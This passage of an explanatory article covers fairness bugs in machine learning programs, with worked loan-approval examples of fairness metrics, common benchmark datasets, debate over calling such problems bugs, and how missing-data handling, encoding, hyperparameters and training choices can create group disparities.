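# Fairness bugs from data preprocessing, training algorithms and hyperparameters in machine learning programs

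## What a fairness bug in an ML program is and how it is measured

In machine learning (ML), a computer learns a decision rule from past examples instead of following one a programmer wrote by hand. Banks use ML to score loan applicants, employers use it to sort job applications, and some US courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The learned rule can treat one group of people worse than another. People usually blame the data, since a rule learned from biased decisions tends to repeat the bias, but the rule also depends on how programmers clean the data, which learning method they pick and how they set its options. Software engineers call it a fairness bug when the result is less fair than the people responsible for the software require.

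Psychometricians began studying the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s, and researchers in machine learning and software engineering took up the subject around 2008. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) collects 100 papers on testing ML software for unfairness, 89% of which had appeared since 2019. Most of the techniques in those papers test the trained model. Only seven of the 41 open-source tools it lists deal with the code that produced the model. One of the seven, Parfait-ML, searches through hyperparameter settings, and three are general toolkits that also cover the data and the trained model.

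### A small loan-approval program

A bank might have a spreadsheet of past borrowers, where each row lists one person's income, years in the current job, savings, housing, sex, and whether the person repaid. The bank wants software that reads a new application and outputs "approve" or "refuse". A simple program for this would have eight steps.

1. Load the spreadsheet.
2. Deal with the gaps. Some people left the savings field blank, so the program either deletes their rows or fills the blanks, for instance with everyone else's average.
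3. Encode. Training algorithms work on numbers, so "rents" and "owns" become columns of zeros and ones.
4. Scale. Incomes run to tens of thousands and years in a job to single digits, so the program puts both on a common range.
5. Choose a training algorithm, the procedure that fits a rule to the data. Logistic regression gives each column a weight and adds them up. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest takes a vote among many such trees.
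6. Set the hyperparameters, which are options that the algorithm does not learn from the data, such as how many questions deep a tree may go. One complete setting of all of them is a configuration.
7. Train. The algorithm runs on most of the rows and produces a model.
8. Score. The model makes predictions for the remaining rows, and the program compares them with what those borrowers did.

The spreadsheet is the data, and the code for the eight steps is the ML program. Step 7 produces the model, which is a set of weights or a tree and is the only part used on new applicants. Steps 2 to 4 are preprocessing, and together with the classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) they form a pipeline.

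Chen and colleagues distinguish two more parts: frameworks, which are libraries such as scikit-learn that supply ready-made training algorithms, and everything outside machine learning, such as data storage and the user interface. This helps locate a fault, because an unfair model looks the same from outside whether the spreadsheet was lopsided, step 2 removed the wrong rows or the library contained a mistake. In *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Zhang, Harman and colleagues add that an error in one part can grow or shrink as it passes through the others, so where a problem appears is a poor guide to where it began.

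### The definition, and how a tester knows that an output is wrong

Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as an imperfection in software that makes its actual fairness differ from what is required of it. They adapted this from Zhang and colleagues' general definition of an ML bug. They write that such a bug can arise within the ML program from improper data processing, the choice of training algorithm or the hyperparameter settings.

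A tester can measure the gap between required and actual fairness, and in everyday use "fairness bug" often means that gap. To show that step 2 causes the gap, the tester has to run the program again with only step 2 changed and see whether the gap changes.

Measuring the gap is not simple, because testers need a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. They call this a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the test oracle problem. A function that adds 10% tax is easy to test, since anyone can check that it returns 55 for a price of 50. The problem is severe in machine learning, where the right output is often unknown. The bank, for example, trains a model because it does not know who will repay. Testing for fairness is harder still, because a single refusal does not reveal unequal treatment and the tester has to consider outputs for different groups together. Brun and Meliou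 (2018) point out in *Software Fairness* that a single bad run can refute an ordinary correctness property, whereas a fairness property is often an aggregate over many runs and depends on the population that supplies the inputs, so the same loan model could pass in one city and fail in another.

Testers use two substitutes. One is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input. For example, a tester can switch the entry for sex in a loan application, run the model again, and expect the same decision, without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. This checks individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. The check is limited because sex is often correlated with other entries, so an application with only that entry changed may not resemble any real applicant.

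The other substitute is a statistical measurement, which checks group fairness by comparing rates between whole groups. Every study of ML programs that Chen and colleagues collected uses statistical measurements.

### Three measures, worked through

Three such measurements recur throughout the research. Each is a subtraction between two groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the program should not discriminate. In the loan example, with women compared to men, they are:

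- Statistical parity difference: SPD = P(approved | woman) − P(approved | man)
- Equal opportunity difference: EOD = TPR(women) − TPR(men)
- Average odds difference: AOD = ½ × [(TPR(women) − TPR(men)) + (FPR(women) − FPR(men))]

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants the model approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it approves. An applicant counts as qualified if the records show that they repaid.

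Suppose the model scores 200 men and 150 women, with these results.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals among the qualified | 80 of 100 | 30 of 50 |
| Approvals among the unqualified | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| All approvals | 90 of 200 | 35 of 150 |
| Approval rate | 0.450 | 0.233 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |

SPD is 0.233 − 0.450 = −0.217. EOD is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The false positive rates differ by −0.05, so AOD is the mean of −0.20 and −0.05, which is −0.125. The negative values mean that women fare worse.

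Some studies report these signed values, while others report absolute values, which hide which group is disadvantaged. If a new preprocessing step moves EOD from −0.10 to +0.10, the absolute value stays at 0.10 even though the model now disadvantages men instead of women. Signed values can cancel when they are averaged. For example, a model that approves qualified women 10 percentage points less often than qualified men, and unqualified women 10 percentage points more often than unqualified men, has an AOD of zero.

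The measures also imply different definitions of a fair program. In the example, half the men are qualified but only a third of the women. If the bank approved qualified and unqualified women at the same rates as the corresponding groups of men, it would approve 40 of the 50 qualified women and 10 of the 100 unqualified women. EOD and AOD would drop to zero, but SPD would not, because 50 approvals among 150 women is a rate of 0.333, still 0.117 below the men's. This remaining gap is more than half of the original SPD, and it comes from the difference in qualification rates between the men and women who applied. To bring SPD to zero without refusing more men, the bank would have to approve 67 or 68 women, when only 50 are qualified. A program can therefore meet a fairness requirement based on EOD while violating one based on SPD.

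Brun and Meliou describe a similar clash between group and individual fairness. Suppose race and income are correlated and a lender approves everyone above a certain income. Two applicants who differ only in race get the same decision, so individual fairness holds, but approval rates differ between races. If the lender equalises the rates, some people of one race get loans while better-paid people of another race do not. Brun and Meliou also show how a program can meet a group fairness requirement without serving its purpose. It might approve only the tall applicants of one race and only the short applicants of the other. If half the applicants of each race were tall and half were short, SPD would be zero.

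EOD and AOD also rely on the assumption that the recorded outcomes correctly show who was qualified. If the labels are biased, for example because the bank's staff chased late payments harder in some neighbourhoods, a model can score perfectly on both metrics and still reproduce the bias.

Chen and colleagues consider it too strict to require an SPD of exactly zero, so engineers choose a tolerance threshold, but there is no settled way to choose it. There is also no settled choice of measure, and AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, offers more than 70.

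The measured EOD also depends on chance. With only 50 qualified women in the example, one more approval among them raises their true positive rate by 0.02. If the applicants are a random sample from a larger population, the EOD of −0.20 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the population's EOD could plausibly be between about −0.36 and −0.04. That range includes values both within and beyond a tolerance of 0.1.

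Some researchers use a permutation test to check whether a gap between groups could be due to chance. They shuffle the group labels among the applicants many times, recompute the gap after each shuffle, and count how often it is at least as large as the original. This helps with small samples, but it doesn't determine how large a gap should count as a bug, and with enough data even a trivial gap will be statistically significant.

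### The datasets behind most of the numbers

Four public datasets turn up again and again. The sizes below are those that Chen and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Records | Source | Prediction | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | 48,842 | 1994 US census | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Credit records | Good or bad credit risk | Sex, in some studies also age |
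| COMPAS | 6,167 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida | New offence within two years | Sex, race |
| Bank Marketing | 30,488 | A Portuguese bank's sales campaign | Customer takes out a term deposit | Age |

Of the 100 papers in the survey, 49 work on income prediction, 33 on credit risk, 26 on recidivism or crime and 24 on deposit subscription. *FairRF* (2026), a study of automated search for fairer models, still uses the datasets for all four tasks, plus one on medical spending. *Software Unfairness Detection in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Alharbi and Abbadeni, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and also found COMPAS, Adult and German Credit among the most frequently used datasets. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) cites a count in which 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets.

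None of the four datasets closely resembles a modern lending decision. Adult is more than thirty years old, and its favourable outcome, earning above $50,000, is not something anybody grants or refuses. German Credit is so small that a study training on 70% of it has only 300 people left for scoring. Once those are split by sex and credit risk, a few people can change EOD noticeably. In Bank Marketing, the "favourable" prediction is that a customer will buy a savings product, which is very different from a benefit that an older customer might be unjustly denied.

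COMPAS has the best-known problem. Its records come from one county in 2013 and 2014, and Chen and colleagues warn that local policing patterns may have introduced a correlation between race and reoffending. The dataset's size also varies between papers. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) gives 18,610 records, about three times the figure in the table. Two studies that both name COMPAS may therefore have trained on quite different sets of people, which matters because deleting rows is a suspected cause of fairness bugs.

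All four are also tabular. In *Software Fairness*, Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 papers and concluded that software engineers had barely studied fairness in image, audio or text data. Findings about imputation or tree depth on a census table may not apply to those kinds of data.

### Whether "bug" is the right word

Suppose a typo in step 3 of the loan program drops the column for people who rent, and the model then refuses more women. Everybody would call that a bug. Suppose instead that step 2 deletes every application with a blank field, as the developer intended and the library's documentation describes, and the model again refuses more women. People disagree about whether this second program has a bug.

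The narrower usage reserves "bug" for code that departs from its specification. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* explains that software can only be judged correct against a specification, and a learned model has none. People turn to machine learning when they cannot write the rules down, and they accept from the start that some predictions will be wrong. Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug" and prefers to ask whether a model fits its purpose. Machine learning libraries do have specifications, and programmers can test them much like other software. Kästner is writing about models, but the argument extends easily to the program around them. If a program deletes rows as documented and the resulting model is unfair, the code is correct but the model does not fit its purpose.

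Brun and Meliou take a broader view, treating fairness, like security and quality, as something software engineers must deliver. They locate the root causes of unfair behaviour in requirements, algorithms, implementation or data. The row deletion is also an imperfection under Chen and colleagues' definition if it makes the program fail to meet the required fairness.

The narrow argument is convincing for single predictions but much less so for group measures. No one can specify which applicants will repay, but a bank can require that EOD stay between −0.05 and 0.05 and check whether its program complies. Kästner himself recommends testing models on subgroups against fairness requirements. When such a requirement is written down, the two camps disagree mostly about vocabulary. The broad usage is harder to justify when there is no written requirement, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that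 fairness testing often goes ahead without formal ones. The researcher then picks the measure and the tolerance, so the "bug" is a failure to meet a standard that the developer never agreed to.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people, and that anyone who wants to assess harm has to study the organisation that uses it. By that argument, both camps are studying the wrong thing. For the bank, assessing harm would mean asking what loan officers do with a refusal and whether an applicant can contest it. An EOD of −0.20 is still real, but the argument counts against treating one closer to zero as proof that applicants are better off.

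The choice of word affects who has to do the repair. If someone reports the row deletion to the library's maintainers, they can close the ticket under the narrow usage, because the function does what its documentation describes. In *What Is a 'Bug'?*, David Widder and Claire Le Goues note that bug reports are fairly often labelled INVALID or WONTFIX, sometimes because the developers intended the behaviour. The bank's own developer made no coding error either, so responsibility passes to whoever sets the requirements, a product manager or a client. If that person never mentioned fairness, there may be no one responsible for the repair. Widder and Le Goues cite a study of 115 software engineers with ethical concerns about their work, many of whom struggled to get support even for straightforward fixes. One reason they heard was that the client had not asked for the fix.

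If "bug" is used broadly, the developer who chose to delete the rows is responsible for the problem and has to try something else, even though the library stays as it is. Widder and Le Goues describe a tool, GenderMag, whose makers deliberately use the word this way. They call design features that make software harder for women to use "bugs" because the word carries moral weight, so teams fix things they would otherwise consider out of scope.

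It is harder to assign responsibility for a fairness bug caused by a default hyperparameter, because the library's developers chose the value and the programmer using the library may have accepted it without looking. Chen and colleagues found no published work that tests ML frameworks for fairness bugs, so there is little evidence on how much responsibility lies with the frameworks' developers.

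## Theory: how steps that ignore group membership produce group differences

A program trained on loan data can reject qualified women more often than qualified men even if the programmer deletes the column for sex. Every step applies the same rule to every row, but the rows of two groups can differ. One group may be smaller, have more blank fields, or have its creditworthiness reflected in different columns. Most of the calculations below use invented numbers, small enough to check by hand, for two groups of borrowers, A and B, where B is the smaller group.

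### Deleting rows with gaps

Suppose the spreadsheet holds 800 people from A and 200 from B, with gaps in 10% of A's rows and 40% of B's. If the program deletes every row with a gap, each group loses 80 people. That leaves 720 from A and 120 from B, so B's share of the data falls from 20% to 14.3%.

B's smaller share may do little harm by itself. If the training algorithm can fit a good rule for each group, and the gaps have nothing to do with repayment, B's rule only becomes less certain. A rate estimated from 120 people has a standard error about 29% larger than one estimated from 200. The harm is greater when a single simple rule has to cover both groups. The algorithm minimises the total error over all rows, and A's rows now outnumber B's by six to one instead of four to one, so the rule fits A better and B worse.

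Deleting incomplete rows can also change how creditworthy B looks. Suppose half of each group repaid. In A, gaps are equally common among repayers and defaulters, so deletion leaves 360 repayers among 720 people, still 50%. In B, 60 of the 100 repayers left a field blank, but 20 of the 100 defaulters did. Deletion leaves 40 repayers and 80 defaulters, so B's rate of positive labels drops to 33.3%. If 20 repayers and 60 defaulters had left a field blank instead, deletion would still have removed 80 rows, but the rate would have risen to 66.7%.

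The order of the steps also affects the measured EOD. If the program deletes rows with missing values before it sets some rows aside for scoring, the scoring excludes those people too, so the EOD covers 90% of A but only 60% of B.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify gaps by what makes them more or less likely.

- Data are **missing completely at random** if the chance of a gap is unrelated to any value, recorded or not. A clerk who loses a random handful of pages creates gaps of this kind.
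- Data are **missing at random** if the chance of a gap depends only on values that the dataset does record. For example, tenants might skip the savings question more often than owners, in a spreadsheet that records housing for everyone.
- Data are **missing not at random** if the chance depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded, as when people with low savings prefer not to state them.

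*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes how data comes to be missing from medical records. Patients with poor access to care have fewer test results, regardless of what the tests would have found. If the records show who belongs to the disadvantaged group, these results are missing at random. If a doctor weighs only patients who look overweight, whether a weight is recorded depends on the weight itself, so the weights are missing not at random.

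Splitting the data by group can change how missing values are classified. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B skip a question by chance, the answers are missing completely at random within each group but not in the whole dataset, because group membership predicts whether an answer is missing. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, prove that data can also be missing completely at random in the whole dataset but not within its groups.

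Programmers can only partly check which kind of missing data they have. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) used a statistical test to reject "completely at random" for the Adult data, the COMPAS data and a list of Titanic passengers. No test on the data alone can tell the other two kinds apart, because that would require knowing the missing values. For example, nobody can tell from the bank's spreadsheet whether the people who left savings blank were richer or poorer than they appear.

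### Filling gaps with the overall mean

Instead of deleting rows with missing values, programmers often fill the gaps, which statisticians call imputation. If savings among the same 1,000 people average $10,000 in A and $5,000 in B, and gaps occur by chance within each group, the 840 recorded entries average $9,286. Filling every gap with that figure overstates the missing savings of B by $4,286 on average and understates those of A by $714.

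This could help some members of B, who now look richer than they are. But the same value now represents 40% of B, rich and poor alike, compared with 10% of A, so the column gives the model less information for separating B's good risks from its bad ones.

Jeong and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy of such filling. They assume that values are missing completely at random within each group, that only one column has gaps, that no other column helps to guess the missing values, and that the program fills in the best possible constant. They measure each group's error as the average squared difference between filled and true values. The difference between the groups' errors is then

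|(p_B − p_A)(m_B − m_A)² + Var_A − Var_B|

where p is a group's share of all the missing entries, m is its mean and Var is its variance. The "best possible constant" is an important assumption, since it is the mean of the *missing* entries, which a real program cannot calculate. In the savings example each group has 80 gaps, so that constant is $7,500, which is $2,500 off for both groups. With equal variances the formula gives a difference of zero. The program in fact uses $9,286, and its average error is six times as large for B as for A. The formula can therefore miss a difference that ordinary mean filling creates.

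Jeong and colleagues suggest filling the gaps in each group separately when the group means differ a lot, where that is legal and ethical. This works in the example, because B's gaps would get $5,000, the correct average. It can fail if data are missing not at random. For example, if B's wealthier members left the field blank, B's recorded savings might still average $5,000 while the missing values average $8,000. B's mean would then be $3,000 too low, and the overall mean only $1,286 too high. The overall mean is closer whenever B's missing values average more than $7,143, the midpoint between B's mean of $5,000 and the overall mean of $9,286.

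Jeanselme and colleagues prove more generally that which mean is more accurate for a group depends partly on the correlation between a value and its chance of being recorded. No one can calculate that correlation from the recorded values alone, so the more accurate mean can differ between two datasets that look identical. Their theorems cover the accuracy of the filled-in values, not the fairness of predictions, but they found similar reversals in predictions when they ran simulations.

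Filling in missing values also erases the fact that a field was blank. Suppose a form asks 100 applicants about earlier defaults. Seventy write "none" and later repay, and 30 leave the field blank and later default. A program that treats "blank" as an answer can sort all 100 correctly. If the program instead fills the blanks with "none", the most common answer, all 100 rows look the same, and it can do no better than approve everyone, which is right for 70 of them.

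Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, turned this into a theorem. They consider the best accuracy a classifier can reach while keeping the groups' true and false positive rates within a chosen tolerance of each other. They prove that, for any loss in accuracy below one third, there is a data distribution for which every way of filling in missing values lowers this best accuracy by at least that much. More data or a more flexible model does not recover the loss. The theorem is about accuracy at a given level of fairness, so it does not show that filling in missing values must widen the gap between groups.

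A simple remedy is to add a column that marks which fields were blank. In theory, this extra information cannot lower the best achievable accuracy, but an algorithm trained on limited data may use it poorly. In one of the scenarios that Jeanselme and colleagues simulated, adding such a column made predictions worse for the smaller group.

No method of filling in missing values suits every model, either. Jeong and colleagues prove that for some data, two classes of models can each be both accurate and fair, but no single filling method allows this for both. A model with no group difference in training can also develop one if its user fills in missing values differently from the developer, for example because the developer kept the training averages private. They give an upper limit on this increase, and the limit grows with the share of missing values in each group and with the difference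 between the two filling methods.

### Integer codes for categories

The loan program turned "rents" and "owns" into separate columns of zeros and ones. A programmer might instead number the categories in a single column. Suppose 300 past borrowers are split evenly among three kinds of housing, and the program fits a straight line to these numbers.

| Housing | Code | Actually repaid | Repayment predicted from the code |
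|---|---|---|---|
| Owns | 0 | 80% | 68.3% |
| Rents | 1 | 40% | 63.3% |
| Lives with relatives | 2 | 70% | 58.3% |

The codes force the prediction to move in equal steps from owners to renters to people living with relatives. If the bank approves everyone with a predicted rate above 60%, it accepts the renters, who are the worst risks, and refuses the people who live with relatives.

Now suppose 60 of the 100 borrowers in B live with relatives, but only 40 of the 200 in A, with the rest of each group split evenly between owning and renting. Repayment depends only on housing. The true positive rate is 0.77 for A and 0.36 for B, so EOD is −0.41. With separate columns, the program would approve owners and people living with relatives. The rates would then be 0.74 for A and 0.88 for B, so EOD would be +0.14. The better encoding still leaves a gap, now in B's favor, because the program would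 reject renters and renting is more common in A.

Logistic regression has the same weakness, since it also gives the coded column only one weight. A decision tree is less affected because, if its hyperparameters allow enough splits, it can single out the renters by testing whether the code is above 0 and whether it is above 1.

### Minimum leaf size

A leaf is an end point of a decision tree. Every record that reaches a leaf gets the same prediction, usually the most common outcome among the training records there. Many libraries let the programmer set a minimum number of records per leaf, so that the tree does not base rules on a few unusual cases.

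Suppose there are 1,000 training records, the minimum leaf size is 50, and the records include 30 qualified women with an unusual profile, perhaps short careers but high savings. These women must share a leaf with at least 20 other people. If the tree puts them with 40 unqualified men, the majority of the leaf is unqualified and the model refuses all 70, which is correct for the men but wrong for the women. If the data contain 100 qualified women in total, these refusals alone lower the women's true positive rate by 0.30.

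With a minimum leaf size of 30, the algorithm could give the women a separate leaf and approve them, if some question separates them from the men. Even without a lower minimum, if they had shared the leaf with 20 unqualified men instead of 40, they would have been the majority and the model would have approved all 50. The effect of the hyperparameter therefore depends on who else ends up in the leaf. A very low minimum also has a drawback for small groups, because a leaf with three women in it may reflect only chance.

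### Noisy and missing features

Programmers drop features (input columns, such as income) to simplify a model, protect privacy or remove a suspected source of bias. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) treats a dropped feature as an extreme case of a noisy one, and shows that noise that is the same for everyone can produce different errors for different groups.

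The analysis assumes conditions that should favour fairness. The true outcome is an exact linear function of the features, the same for both groups, and the amount of training data is unlimited. The program records each feature with random noise that averages zero and does not depend on the group, then fits a linear regression. Because an unusually high reading is partly noise, the best prediction is closer to the overall average than the reading alone would suggest. With one feature, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)), where z is the true feature and u is the noise.

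In Khani and Liang's example, the outcome equals the feature. The feature averages 1 in one group and 4 in the other, with variances of 0.5 and 1, and the noise added to it has a variance of 1. The group with the low average is twice as large. (The paper's text gives the opposite ratio, but its results fit only this one.) The feature's overall variance is 8/3, so the slope is 8/11. Predictions are on average 0.27 too high in the low group and 0.55 too low in the high group, a difference of 0.82. If the programmer dropped the feature, the model would predict the overall average of 2 for everyone, and the difference would grow to 3.

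On average, the noise makes predictions more generous for the group with lower scores, but a yes-or-no decision can reverse this advantage. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a predicted score of at least 3, and people are qualified if their true score exceeds 3. Qualified people in the low group have an average true score of about 3.2, and someone with that score has a 43% chance of approval. In the high group, qualified people average about 4.3, and someone with that score has an 82% chance. The low group has a lower true positive rate, even though its predictions are more generous.

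Adding a column for group membership brings each group's average error to zero, because the regression can set a separate starting level for each group. But in the example, two people with the same true score would get predictions 1.8 apart if they belonged to different groups. Khani and Liang also show that if the groups later come to have the same average, a model without the column immediately stops producing the difference in average error, while a model with it still produces part of that difference until enough new training data arrive.

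Removing a spurious feature, one that is associated with the outcome in the training data without being a real reason for it, can lower accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) study this effect in linear regression without noise, where the model has more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the algorithm's built-in selection rule determines which one it returns. Removing a feature changes which set is selected. Accuracy can fall unevenly across groups even if each spurious feature occurs equally often with every outcome.

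### Regularisation, model size and training time

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the error that the training algorithm minimises. The penalty makes the model less sensitive to chance patterns. A hyperparameter, often written λ, sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression, a common form, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error.

Suppose regular payslips predict repayment in group A, and regular rent payments predict it in group B. Each column is +1 or −1 for members of its own group and 0 for everyone else. The penalty shrinks each weight to s / (s + λ) of its full size, where s is the group's share of the data. With λ = 0.1, A's weight shrinks to 89% of its full size and B's to 67%. After the row deletion described earlier, which cut B's share to 14.3%, the figures are 90% for A and 59% for B. The same penalty shrinks B's weight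 more because fewer rows support it.

This example has no noise. With noise, a very weak penalty also causes error, because chance patterns in B's few rows can then set its weight. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2025) analyses both effects in ridge regression and in a variant that imitates a simple neural network. In the paper, a shared model amplifies bias if the difference in expected test error between groups is larger than it would be with a separate model for each group. The theory implies that an intermediate penalty or training time may best avoid amplification, and that a larger model does not always remove the difference between groups.

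Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, recommend a simpler remedy, which is to train for longer and use larger models. They study gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps. They split the total error into a majority part and a much smaller minority part, and assume that the error surface is smooth and well-behaved. Under those conditions, each point where training can settle lies close to one where training on the majority alone could settle. Almost everywhere else, a step that lowers the total error also lowers the majority's error. Training may therefore first approach a model that suits the majority and only later, slowly, adjust to the minority.

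They illustrate this with a single weight x. The majority's error is x²/2, lowest at x = 0, and the minority's is δ(x − c)²/2, lowest at x = c, where the small number δ represents the imbalance. With δ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, starting from −2c, training takes about 525 steps to reach the majority's optimum and roughly 230 more to cover 90% of the remaining distance to the overall optimum. But the overall optimum is only about 0.01c, so the minority gains almost nothing from those extra steps. Longer training helps the minority only if the model is flexible enough to serve both groups.

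Their experiments used such models. On the Adult data, they treated women with high incomes, 3% of the training set, as the minority. A neural network needed about five times as many passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy on these women as to reach 90% accuracy overall. Accuracy among high-income women is the women's true positive rate, so stopping training early would have left that rate low. In image tests with the strongest imbalance, the largest network needed about two and a half times as many passes for the minority, and the smallest five and a half times.

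Bachoc and colleagues disagree with Subramonian and colleagues partly because they measured different things. Bachoc and colleagues mostly report accuracy on the training data, where a large model can score well by memorising the few minority cases. Subramonian and colleagues focus on error on new data, which memorising can increase. Bachoc and colleagues also warn that very large models may pick up spurious correlations. There is a fairly strong case against stopping training very early, but a weaker one for training as long as possible.

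### Predictions that an experiment could refute

Several of these mechanisms lead to predictions that a tester can check by changing one thing in a program.

| Change | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| After row deletion, give B's remaining rows more weight to restore its original share | If the smaller share caused the change in EOD, most of the change disappears | EOD stays where deletion left it |
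| Renumber the categories in a coded column | EOD can change a lot for logistic regression and less for a deep tree | The tree's EOD changes more |
| Lower the minimum leaf size, in data built to contain a separable subgroup of 30 | The subgroup's true positive rate jumps at some value of 30 or less | The rate rises gradually, or jumps above 30 |
| Add equal noise to all features | Differences in error grow only between groups with different means, variances or sizes | They also grow between groups with matching distributions |
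| Strengthen the ridge penalty | The weights that mainly serve the small group shrink fastest | All weights shrink in the same proportion |

Khani and Liang ran the noise test on three datasets. The differences grew for most of the groupings they tried, but not between male and female law students, whose features had similar means and variances. That fits their theory, even though real data do not meet its assumptions.

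The effect of row deletion is harder to predict. *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) found deletion to be the fairest option on average, which refutes the simple expectation that it always harms the group that loses more rows. The finding is still consistent with the arithmetic, because deletion can raise or lower a group's rate of positive labels depending on who left the gaps, as the example of B's repayers and defaulters showed.

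Some theorems prove only that a troublesome distribution exists, such as the one by Feng and colleagues and the proof that no method of filling in missing values suits every model. Experiments cannot refute these theorems, but they can show how often real data resemble those distributions.

The simplified models also leave out much of what happens in a real program. They usually change one step and hold the rest fixed, although the ridge example shows that an earlier deletion can make a later penalty affect B more. They often treat columns as unrelated, but in real data, dropping a savings column may change little because income carries similar information. Many of the formulas describe squared error in numerical predictions, and squared error can favour one group while approval decisions favour the other. None of these works gives a formula for how a decision tree's successive splits treat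 a small group, so the argument about leaf size rests on worked examples.

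## Experiments that change one preprocessing step

The arithmetic on deleted rows and coded categories shows what a preprocessing step can do, but not how often it does so in real programs. To find out, a researcher can run a program with and without the step and compare the predictions. *Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) did this for 69 steps in 37 pipelines. Other researchers have changed single steps under tighter control, or built tools that show programmers where in their code a group loses records.

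### Counting the predictions that a step changes

Biswas and Rajan train the full pipeline, take out one step, train again, and score both models on the same test records. They keep only the records whose prediction differs between the two models. For each group, they count the people who get a favourable prediction only with the step, subtract those who get one only without it, and divide by the size of the group. The step's effect on SPD is the difference between the groups:

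Effect on SPD = (gained_w − lost_w) / n_w − (gained_m − lost_m) / n_m

In this formula, w stands for women, m for men, and n for the number of each in the test data. People whose prediction stays the same add equally to the approval rates with and without the step, so the result equals the SPD with the step minus the SPD without it. A positive value means the step moved predictions in women's favour, which makes the program fairer if women were behind and less fair if they were already ahead.

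Counting individual changes also reveals effects that SPD misses. If a step causes the model to approve ten women it would have rejected and reject ten it would have approved, SPD doesn't change, even though 20 people get a different decision. A version for EOD works the same way but counts only qualified people.

Many programs would crash if their encoder were removed, so Biswas and Rajan instead replace it with a reference step, a different encoder that does the same job. The result is the difference between the two encoders, so it can change if the researcher picks another reference.

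One of their examples is a pipeline for the German Credit data with two transformers. One is SelectKBest, a scikit-learn function that keeps only the columns most strongly associated with the outcome. Including it changes the prediction from good to bad credit risk for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men. Its effect on SPD is −0.011 − (−0.036) = +0.025, so it favours women, but only in the sense that a smaller share of them lose a good rating.

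| Version of the pipeline | SPD |
|---|---|
| Both transformers | 0.005 |
| Without SelectKBest (calculated from its effect) | −0.020 |
| Neither transformer | −0.117 |

These percentages represent very few people. German Credit contains 310 women and 690 men. If the program holds out 30% of the records for scoring, 1.1% of the held-out women is one person and 3.6% of the held-out men is about seven. If the held-out records are treated as a random sample, the effect of 0.025 has a standard error of about 0.017, so a single run could not distinguish it from zero. Repeating the run with other random splits helps, but every split draws on the same 1,000 people.

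### Results from 37 pipelines

The pipelines came from three sources, including Kaggle, a website where people share data science code. Biswas and Rajan had studied models from Kaggle in 2020. The pipelines use five datasets: Adult, German Credit, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and the list of Titanic passengers. Biswas and Rajan ran each experiment ten times.

| Kind of step | What they found |
|---|---|
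| Deleting or filtering rows | Can introduce bias by changing who is in the data |
| Creating custom features | Can have a large effect |
| Encoding categories | The effect depends on the classifier |
| Resampling | The most unfairness of any kind of step |
| Selecting features | Often increases unfairness |
| Scaling | Fair in most pipelines |

People wrote most of this code for their own purposes, so the results provide some evidence about ordinary practice. But nobody assigned the steps to the pipelines at random. For example, programmers usually resample when one outcome is rare, so resampling may look worse than scaling partly because it appears in programs with harder data. Controlled experiments on one kind of step at a time help to separate the effect of the step from the effect of the data.

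### Deleting rows

*Fairness-Aware Instrumentation of Preprocessing Pipelines for Machine Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tests a pipeline on the Adult data that deletes every row with a missing value. The deletion removed 6% of the high-earning women in the training data, compared with 3.9% of the high-earning men. It also removed 17.1% of the low-earning Asian or Pacific Islander women, compared with 8.9% of the low-earning white women.

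The full counts show that deletion does not make women look poorer, although the figures above suggest it does. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2019) lists how many people of each kind the Adult training file contains before and after the same deletion.

| | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 1,179 | 1,112 | 5.7% |
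| Women, low income | 9,592 | 8,670 | 9.6% |
| Men, high income | 6,662 | 6,396 | 4.0% |
| Men, low income | 15,128 | 13,984 | 7.6% |

Deletion removes an even larger share of low-earning women, so the rate of high incomes among the remaining women rises from 10.9% to 11.4%. Among men it rises from 30.6% to 31.4%. The difference between the two rates grows only from 0.196 to 0.200, and women's share of the data falls from 33.1% to 32.4%. Changes this small would have much effect only on a very sensitive model.

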